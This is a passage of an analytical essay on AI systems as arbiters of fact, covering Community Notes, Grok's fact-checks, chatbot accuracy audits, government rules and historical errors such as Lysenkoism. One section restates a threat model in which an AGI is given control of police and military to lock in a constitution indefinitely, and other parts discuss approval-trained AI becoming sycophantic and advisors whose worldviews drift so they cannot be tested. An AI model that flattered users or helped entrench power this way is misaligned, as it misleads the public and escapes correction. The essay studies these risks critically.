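Notes are much worse on speed and coverage. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to fact-check. It started with 47,899 such requests, a 10% random sample from January and February 2026. Removing deleted posts and replies left 29,294 posts. Only 3.3% of these had a visible note when the researchers checked at least seven months later. The typical visible note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, when many people had presumably already seen the post.

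Many of these posts didn't need a correction. Among those that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a visible note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. If we take Grok's verdicts as a rough guide to the truth, a visible note multiplies the odds that a post is false by about 4.4. The absence of a note lowers those odds by only about 5%, so a reader should learn almost nothing from it. But people may still treat a missing note as evidence that a post is true. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

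NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that X had not flagged 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November 2026 midterms, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed Meta's notes in the same election and found that they did catch politicians, but that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

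Community Notes also can't confirm that a doubted claim is true, because X's code prevents notes that support a post from appearing. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than critical notes (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X plans to allow supporting notes eventually. Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims, with only 8% of verdicts from 39 organisations rating a claim true. Someone who sees only corrections could learn to doubt everything, including accurate claims.

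A verdict in this system stays open, because new ratings can remove a note after it appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that ratings become more polarised once a note is visible, and that negative ratings from a small group with a different viewpoint contribute directly to notes disappearing. This could remove bad notes, or it could let a determined minority suppress good ones. Reopening a verdict protects against lasting error only if it happens because of new evidence rather than a change in who is voting.

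### When an AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement and also using the ratings to train the AI writers.

The largest AI writer is X's own. It works in five steps.

1. Posts enter its queue when users request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true.
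2. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and drops most of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and draft notes. X has trained one of them on what raters previously found helpful.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources don't match the images in a post.
5. People rate the published note. If the first few ratings are bad enough, another model deletes it.

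Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters approved. When it and another writer both covered a post, it was first 60% of the time. Across all writers, the number of approved notes per day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

Outside researchers have also found that raters like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Among politically moderate raters, the AI's notes scored about ten percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. A smaller share of the AI's notes reached the public (13% against 18%), but the AI usually had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. In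 ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had an average score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) makes a wider comparison and reports approval rates of 14.1% for AI notes and 9.0% for human ones.

These results measure approval, and X also judges its AI writers by approval at nearly every step. To gain access, an AI writer must submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that people find helpful. A writer with a higher approval rate may then publish more notes, up to 500 a day. None of these tests checks the notes against the facts. Chatbots trained on users' approval have already become sycophantic. Pleasing two opposed camps is much harder than pleasing one user, and false claims are less likely to do it, but training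 a writer on their approval would not discourage errors that both camps share.

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work, but judging by their figures, it seems to have replaced some too. If X's AI writer accounted for 52% of approved notes when the total was up by 86%, everyone else was producing 0.48 × 1.86, or about 0.89 times the earlier total. Humans had written all the earlier notes, so their output of approved notes would have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate combines a share from June with a growth rate from September, and human volunteers may have left for other reasons. They may also have stopped writing notes on posts that an AI had already covered. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

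A single company's models therefore now supply much of the evidence. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. X states that the notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its staff cannot edit them. Both claims can be true, and X has published its writer's code. But a company can influence a debate without editing notes, by choosing which model writes them and how it is trained. Human raters can limit this influence if they check the notes independently.

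### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Many people skip the notes and ask a chatbot directly. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok typically answers within a minute. In Wack and Warren's sample, it gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note.

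Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because experts disagree with each other. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). We can infer little from these rates about the accuracy of Grok-3 or the fact-checkers.

Wack and Warren found that, of the questioned posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. They gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. When that model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These results show that Grok does not approve everything, but they are weaker evidence that it is accurate, because two chatbots that search the same web can repeat the same mistake.

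Grok also gives users little evidence to check. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Community Notes contributors link to their sources, so a reader can follow the link and reject a bad note. A user who accepts a verdict from Grok without a source lacks the evidence they would need to revise it.

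NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is a concern because people see them without choosing to consult an AI.

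### Audits of factual answers

Other audits have been less favourable. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its corrections. Publishing a correction evidently isn't enough to change a chatbot's answers, even when the chatbot could in principle find the correction.

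Full Fact has also begun a regular benchmark. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* describes a ten-week audit of five leading models, which found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. The title of Full Fact's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests a different problem from lock-in. An error that disappears overnight can still mislead people who asked on Sunday, but it is unlikely to become a society's settled belief.

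In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others. OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were working to reduce invented answers, and all four companies have released newer models since the audit.

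These rates don't measure how often a typical answer is wrong, because auditors choose important or difficult questions. The rates are also calculated separately for each chatbot, but society-wide error depends more on whether chatbots make the same mistakes. If one chatbot is wrong a third of the time and another a tenth of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in thirty. If the second makes only mistakes that the first also makes, both will be wrong on one question in ten, and comparing their answers would never expose the second one's errors. Auditors could measure this overlap with little extra work by recording which wrong answer each chatbot gives.

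### Rules about what an AI may treat as true

Governments can influence many AI systems at once. In the United States, the main example is an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", for which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may build in ideological judgements only if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

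The order applies only to what the government buys, and vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's instructions or test results. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office asked agencies to obtain such documents and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. They must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to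 the authorities.

In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that turned these duties into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking its model's output, and at least 90% of sampled answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer. To stop models from avoiding politics altogether, the document includes a list of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

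Some evidence suggests that the Chinese rules affect answers. In September 2025, a US government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. This is consistent with the tests that providers have to pass, but the centre belongs to a rival government, and censored training data could produce the same pattern without rules for AI. The rules can also affect people outside China, because many Chinese models are available for anyone to download. The effect of the US order is harder to isolate, since a vendor may be able to comply by disclosing more without changing any answers.

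The best argument for official rules is that somebody will decide how an AI frames its answers even without them. A company can change a model's instructions overnight without telling anyone, whereas a published rule gives citizens and courts something to challenge. A government that uses AI to decide on benefits or medical care also has good reason to insist on truthful answers. Requiring an AI to cite sources or admit uncertainty can make errors easier to find.

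However, officials may be wrong or self-interested, and their errors would reach every model the rule covers. A vendor that could lose a large contract may avoid anything an official might dislike, even if the rule permits it. "Neutrality" is also hard to define on questions where one side is mostly right about the facts. The danger is greatest when a rule prescribes conclusions rather than methods. If a model must treat a claim as settled, new evidence can't change its answer, as with a dogmatic prior. The US order's truth-seeking principle concerns method, but the order also decides in advance which ideas count as dogma. The Chinese rules prescribe many conclusions directly.

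### The four questions compared

| Arbiter | Who supplies the evidence? | Can anyone reopen a verdict? | Does anyone score verdicts against later facts? | Do users have an independent alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Volunteers and AI writers, mostly X's own | Yes, through new ratings | Researchers check samples | Yes, but Grok isn't independent of the notes it writes |
| Grok's replies on X | Grok, often without naming a source | Users can ask again | Researchers check samples | Yes, other chatbots and news outlets |
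| Other chatbots | Training data and web searches | The company can update the model | Outside auditors check samples | Yes, if people look for one |
| US procurement order | Vendors | Agencies can press a vendor or end its contract | The order doesn't require it | Yes, outside federal agencies |
| Chinese rules | Providers, within official limits | Mainly officials | Providers test against approved answers | Limited within mainland China |

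The question about scoring has the weakest answers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes scoring systems in which an AI would collect a source's past statements, compare the source's factual claims with primary documents and its predictions with what happened, and publish a reliability rating for each kind of claim. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person assessed, and expects winning people's trust to be harder than the technical work.

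An arbiter could face the same test. Re-examining a hundred claims a year after the verdicts would usually be enough to distinguish an arbiter that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. An outsider would have to choose the claims at random, because an arbiter that chose its own could pick easy ones. The outsider would also need evidence that didn't depend on the arbiter's verdicts. Articles by journalists who had relied on a verdict, for example, would agree with it even if it was wrong.

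Tracing every claim to its original source, as Forethought suggests, would reveal articles that cite one another in a circle. On controversial subjects, Forethought also suggests letting users choose which sources to treat as the standard. That would make the ratings more acceptable to people who distrust official sources, but two users with different standards could then disagree about whether the same arbiter was reliable, even after watching it for years.

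## Historical errors that lasted, and forecasts of lasting error under AI

Checking an arbiter's verdicts after a year would miss any error that takes decades to discover. Historians have documented several such errors from before AI. The Soviet state enforced a false theory of heredity, and doctors overlooked the main cause of stomach ulcers even though nobody stopped them from looking for it.

### Lysenko's theory of heredity

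Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian agronomist, made his name in the late 1920s with vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He claimed that this would greatly increase yields and that plants would pass the change on to their offspring. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how leading plant scientists called in 1929 for thorough tests before farms adopted the method. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it anyway. Forced collectivisation had brought hunger, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists promised them in four or five.

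By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took an unrealistic amount of work and could do harm, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, so no bad harvest could count against his theory. The belief that tails come from careless tosses protected a false belief about a coin in much the same way.

The state then removed Lysenko's critics. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences, and Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had helped Lysenko early on, died of starvation in prison in 1943. Biologists still taught genetics and criticised Lysenko until August 1948, when the academy held a session that Stalin had approved. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko closed by announcing that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved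 his report. Seven of the eight defenders eventually recanted. Several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted. The campaign also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists would have needed for new experiments.

Some of the evidence against Lysenko came to count in his favour. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yield, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but he told the session that his work rested on Lysenko's approach. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". An outsider who counted public statements would have greatly overestimated how many biologists believed Lysenko's theory.

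The field could recover quickly once the threat receded because so many biologists had only been pretending to agree. Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the academy presidency, and physics institutes began to set up genetics laboratories. But he kept his influence with the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and genetics fully returned to education only after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964. The error had official support for about 33 years, although the full ban on genetics lasted only from 1948 to the mid-1950s. A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko continued until the mid-1980s, and in 2014 a state programme in Russia helped fund a book that presents him as a great scientist.

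Biologists abroad had carried on with genetics throughout. The Soviet Union could not prevent the discovery of DNA's double helix, which made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Soviet allies also gave up the doctrine at different times. Hungarian scientists were criticising it by 1953, while Romania kept it until the mid-1960s.

### Ulcers without bacteria

In the usual account of the ulcer case, one flawed study misled a whole field. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant bacteria, but doctors supposedly accepted his result and spent three decades treating acid instead of infection.

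Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in any detail, whereas 145 mentioned acid. The database tags could have missed some papers, and papers in other languages might differ. But most researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything.

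Doctors had reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't replicate their results. Pathologists had seen small curved bacteria in stomachs since 1870 but dismissed them as contaminants, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*. Surgeons found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion helped patients, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Stress also became a popular explanation, especially after ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War. One theory from 1950 attributed ulcers to the ratio between everything that promotes them and the patient's resistance. That theory seems able to explain any patient, and its list of causes left out bacteria.

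The acid theory was partly right, which made it harder to overturn. Doctors who reduced acid saw patients improve, and they had no results from antibiotics to compare this with. Karl likewise had no results to compare from the migraine treatment he never tried.

In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused chronic inflammation of the stomach. Their colleagues were sceptical at first but accepted the link with ulcers within a few years. Researchers had neglected the bacterial explanation for at least four decades, but their belief wasn't locked in. Nobody had produced strong evidence against it, and it changed fairly quickly once someone did.

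The case matters here because philosophers have used it as their main example of one widely read mistake leading a whole field astray, which is roughly what people fear from AI. Radomski and colleagues doubt that history offers a good replacement. They can name only a few prominent cases of a field wrongly abandoning or ignoring a better hypothesis, including Mendel's genetics and continental drift, and they don't think wide circulation of a misleading result explains any of them. A more widely read mistake also has more potential critics, and disputes usually split a field rather than unite it in error. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, but readers can look for flaws in a published study because it describes its method. They have much less to check when an AI answer gives no sources.

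### The errors that nobody has found

Any list of historical errors includes only those that someone eventually corrected. Suppose a hundred errors began in 1900. Fifty of them have a 3% chance of being exposed each year, and the other fifty have no chance. By now, historians would have found about 49 errors, which had lasted around 30 years on average. They might conclude that societies correct their mistakes within a generation or two, because their list would contain no evidence of the fifty errors that are never exposed.

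The list is also biased in the other direction, toward long-lasting errors, because few people write histories of errors that lasted six months. So the cases of Lysenko and ulcers can show how an error survives, but not how often errors survive or how long the longest one has lasted.

### Advisors that agree about next month

Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, describes a future in which false beliefs become entrenched even though developers have broadly solved the problem of making AI do what they intend. In the story, set in 2028, people choose AI advisors that suit their politics. The American right, the far left and the middle each have their own. A fourth advisor, used by hedge funds and a few academics, is the most accurate but is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to.

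People begin to give their advisors money to bet against each other. The accurate advisor wins at first, but its advantage shrinks for three reasons:

- All the advisors come to agree about precise facts in the near future.
- The losing advisors develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant.
- They also develop worldviews that are extremely difficult to test.

The advisors then compete for people who haven't yet committed to one, because these people are easier to persuade than a rival's loyal users. Eventually most people with money and power are loyal to one advisor and defer to it more and more.

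The merging theorem gives reason to expect the first step, though the advisors could still disagree about other things, as Ruth and Karl did about the two mints. Gooen adds a financial motive. Suppose one advisor gives each event in a series a 60% chance, another gives each an 80% chance, and 80% of the events happen. The first advisor can stop losing money by copying its rival's numbers or by refusing to bet. If it copies them, its record will soon look as good as its rival's, and users won't be able to tell from recent bets which advisor to trust on other subjects.

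The scenario comes without probabilities, and some current evidence points the other way. Most people use a few general-purpose chatbots rather than partisan ones, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment an agreeable AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Gooen also leaves open how much of an advantage honest AI systems will have in persuading people. The scenario ends with society divided into hostile camps rather than united around a single error, so each camp has opponents who are motivated to find its mistakes, though they may have no way of getting it to listen.

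### Which way early choices push

Forethought, a research organisation, has published several essays on whether AI will make societies better or worse at working out what is true. One of them, *The good, the bad and the ugly*, says either could happen, because improvement and decline both reinforce themselves. People with good reasoning tools can recognise and build better ones, while people with bad tools can't tell which ones to replace. Feedback loops through training data can spread accurate answers as well as errors. People may also keep trusting a flawed early system because they are used to it.

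In the past, several things stopped such trends from running forever, and the essay argues that AI could weaken each of them.

Distorting what people believe used to take a lot of human effort. Lysenko needed thousands of officials, editors and professors to cooperate, and some did so half-heartedly. An AI could do much of that work without private doubts. People and institutions adapt to new kinds of deception, but AI may change faster than they can adapt. People can also usually check claims against reality or hear from other communities. They could lose some of that access if most of their information came through one AI.

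Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, argues that people are more willing to support a new method of finding the truth before they know what it will conclude, because they expect it to support their views. They may oppose it once it has contradicted those views. A government might therefore agree today to have an independent AI review its policies, but refuse the same proposal after seeing the first review. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden also warns that if people's judgement gets bad enough, they may become unable to recognise better sources and switch to them.

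These arguments show that early choices could matter, but not how much. A process can reinforce itself and still die out, as the echoes did below the threshold in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Nobody has measured how strong the processes Forethought describes are. Finnveden says the case for lasting effects is weaker than the case that AI will have a large influence on beliefs.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also gives a reason to worry less about a slow start in building truth-seeking tools. It predicts that as AI takes over more research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly. A society that had neglected them could then catch up, if someone with the computing power still wanted the truth.

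### Whether AI could preserve a belief indefinitely

The most ambitious argument for lasting lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a single government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a certain constitution forever. It could

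1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal,
2. give that AGI control of the police and the military, or make their robots obey the constitution,
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, and
4. regularly reload the original to check that its successors haven't drifted from its goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

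Copying makes the stored goal extremely durable, but it protects a mistake in the original just as well as it protects the truth. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and the AGI restores all copies each year to whatever the majority contains. A single copy would probably be corrupted within a century. With nine copies, at least five would have to be corrupted in the same year for the original to be lost, which would happen about once in 80 million years.

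Ageing and succession helped end Lysenko's influence, and AGI could remove both. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. People might also become able to edit their own minds. A zealot could then deliberately adopt a dogmatic prior by choosing to be permanently certain of a religion.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who could hold power for 10 years might use the time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If it stays at 10% in every period, the regime will eventually fall, but it would still have a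 35% chance of surviving ten periods, totaling more than 10,000 years.

#### Replies

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson replies to an earlier version of the argument. He objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep changing it, and it tends to stop working well as it ages. He also argues that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could keep competing. He thinks the argument requires a single AI to get far ahead of everyone else, and he doubts this will happen.

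Firms and software show that a long life isn't enough to prevent the drift Hanson describes, but no firm has been able to consult an exact copy of its founder. The four-step plan is designed to prevent that drift. Its weak point is the first step, because developers can't yet give an AI a precise goal and be confident that the AI will keep it. Even a perfectly preserved AGI would have to apply its constitution to situations its authors never imagined, and its answers could surprise them.

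In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky concedes that lock-in is one of the least developed parts of his case for the importance of this century. He suggests that technology could plausibly remove several obstacles that kept past rulers from freezing their societies, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring everybody. Competition between societies seems the hardest obstacle to remove. It could still end if the first country to develop very advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory permanently, or if defence became much easier than attack.

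Karnofsky also points out that a society that avoids lock-in has to keep avoiding it, while one that wants lock-in may need to succeed only once. Hanson instead concludes that a central authority powerful enough to restrain competition, even for good reasons, could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

All of this concerns values and institutions more than factual beliefs. No experiment can refute a preference for one constitution over another, but a regime that preserved a false belief about crops or weapons would lose harvests or battles, and competitors could exploit the mistake. Without competitors, it could stay wrong for much longer. The false beliefs most likely to last would be those that did the regime no harm, such as a flattering account of how it came to power. Gooen thinks such beliefs deserve more attention than they get, because beliefs may change people's values more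 than values change their beliefs.

### Competitors and evidence from outside

Competition between AI advisors corrects errors only if users can tell which advisor is better and are willing to switch. A forecasting contest reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows why the first condition matters. The platform Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI bots. A team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Including more bots made the result worse, and the organisers could pick out the good ones only because they had scores for all of them.

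Evidence that doesn't pass through an AI can help even when an authority controls everything people publish. Farm workers could see that Lysenko's techniques didn't work, and many wrote to the government to say so. But seeing the evidence isn't always enough, as pathologists saw stomach bacteria under their own microscopes for a century without recognising their significance.

Regular testing against real outcomes isn't enough to correct an error either. Lysenko's errors lasted even though each year's harvest tested his claims. Borinskaya and colleagues report that Soviet ideologists also planned a session to condemn quantum theory and relativity, and that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. The state presumably had more to lose from a failed bomb than from another bad harvest, which it could blame on saboteurs or the weather. Outcomes correct a powerful institution's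 errors when it needs the right answer and can't easily explain away a wrong one.

### Forecasts and proofs

In forecasting, someone determines the correct answer to every question and a formula scores the forecasts, so forecasters can't improve their results by being charming or popular. AI has improved very quickly under these conditions. Wilson reports the bot team's scores against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

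| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records.

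Machine-checked proofs provide an even stricter test. An author, human or AI, writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so readers don't have to trust the author. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap. A proof checker would have rejected it immediately. Readers still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a checked proof about a model of an epidemic shows what follows from the model, not that a real epidemic will behave that way.

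Success at forecasts and proofs shows that an AI is capable, but it is weak evidence about the AI's answers to questions that no observation or proof has settled. Suppose two advisors predict inflation equally well but disagree about whether a tariff caused it. Next month's figures may fit both explanations. Unless someone changes the tariff in a way that lets economists compare the results, the advisors could go on predicting equally well without ever resolving their disagreement.

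Training widens the gap. Developers can reward an AI for a correct forecast or a valid proof. When they have no outcome to check an answer against, they often have to rely on whether people like it, which can produce sycophancy. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* makes a similar distinction between building technology, which usually provides quick feedback, and understanding policy, strategy or philosophy, which usually doesn't. An AI could therefore earn people's trust on questions where its answers can be checked, and would lose it on other questions only if people had some way of noticing its mistakes there.

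Some questions will be answered too late for the answers to be useful. Suppose one advisor gives each of several independent events an 80% chance, another gives each 60%, and 80% is the correct probability. It takes about fifty events for the evidence to favour the first advisor by 100 to 1. If the events are all a month away, people will know which advisor to prefer within a month, but if they are all in 2056, people will have to wait 30 years. Events that far away may also depend on the same few wars or inventions, in which case fifty of them would provide far less evidence than fifty independent events.

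Forethought suggests avoiding the wait by training capable models only on old data and asking them about events that have since happened. Researchers could do the same with the history of science. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 1950, ask it what causes ulcers, and see whether it repeats the experts' views on acid and stress or recommends a closer look at the bacteria. The test would show whether an AI can detect errors in its sources, but only errors that people have since corrected.
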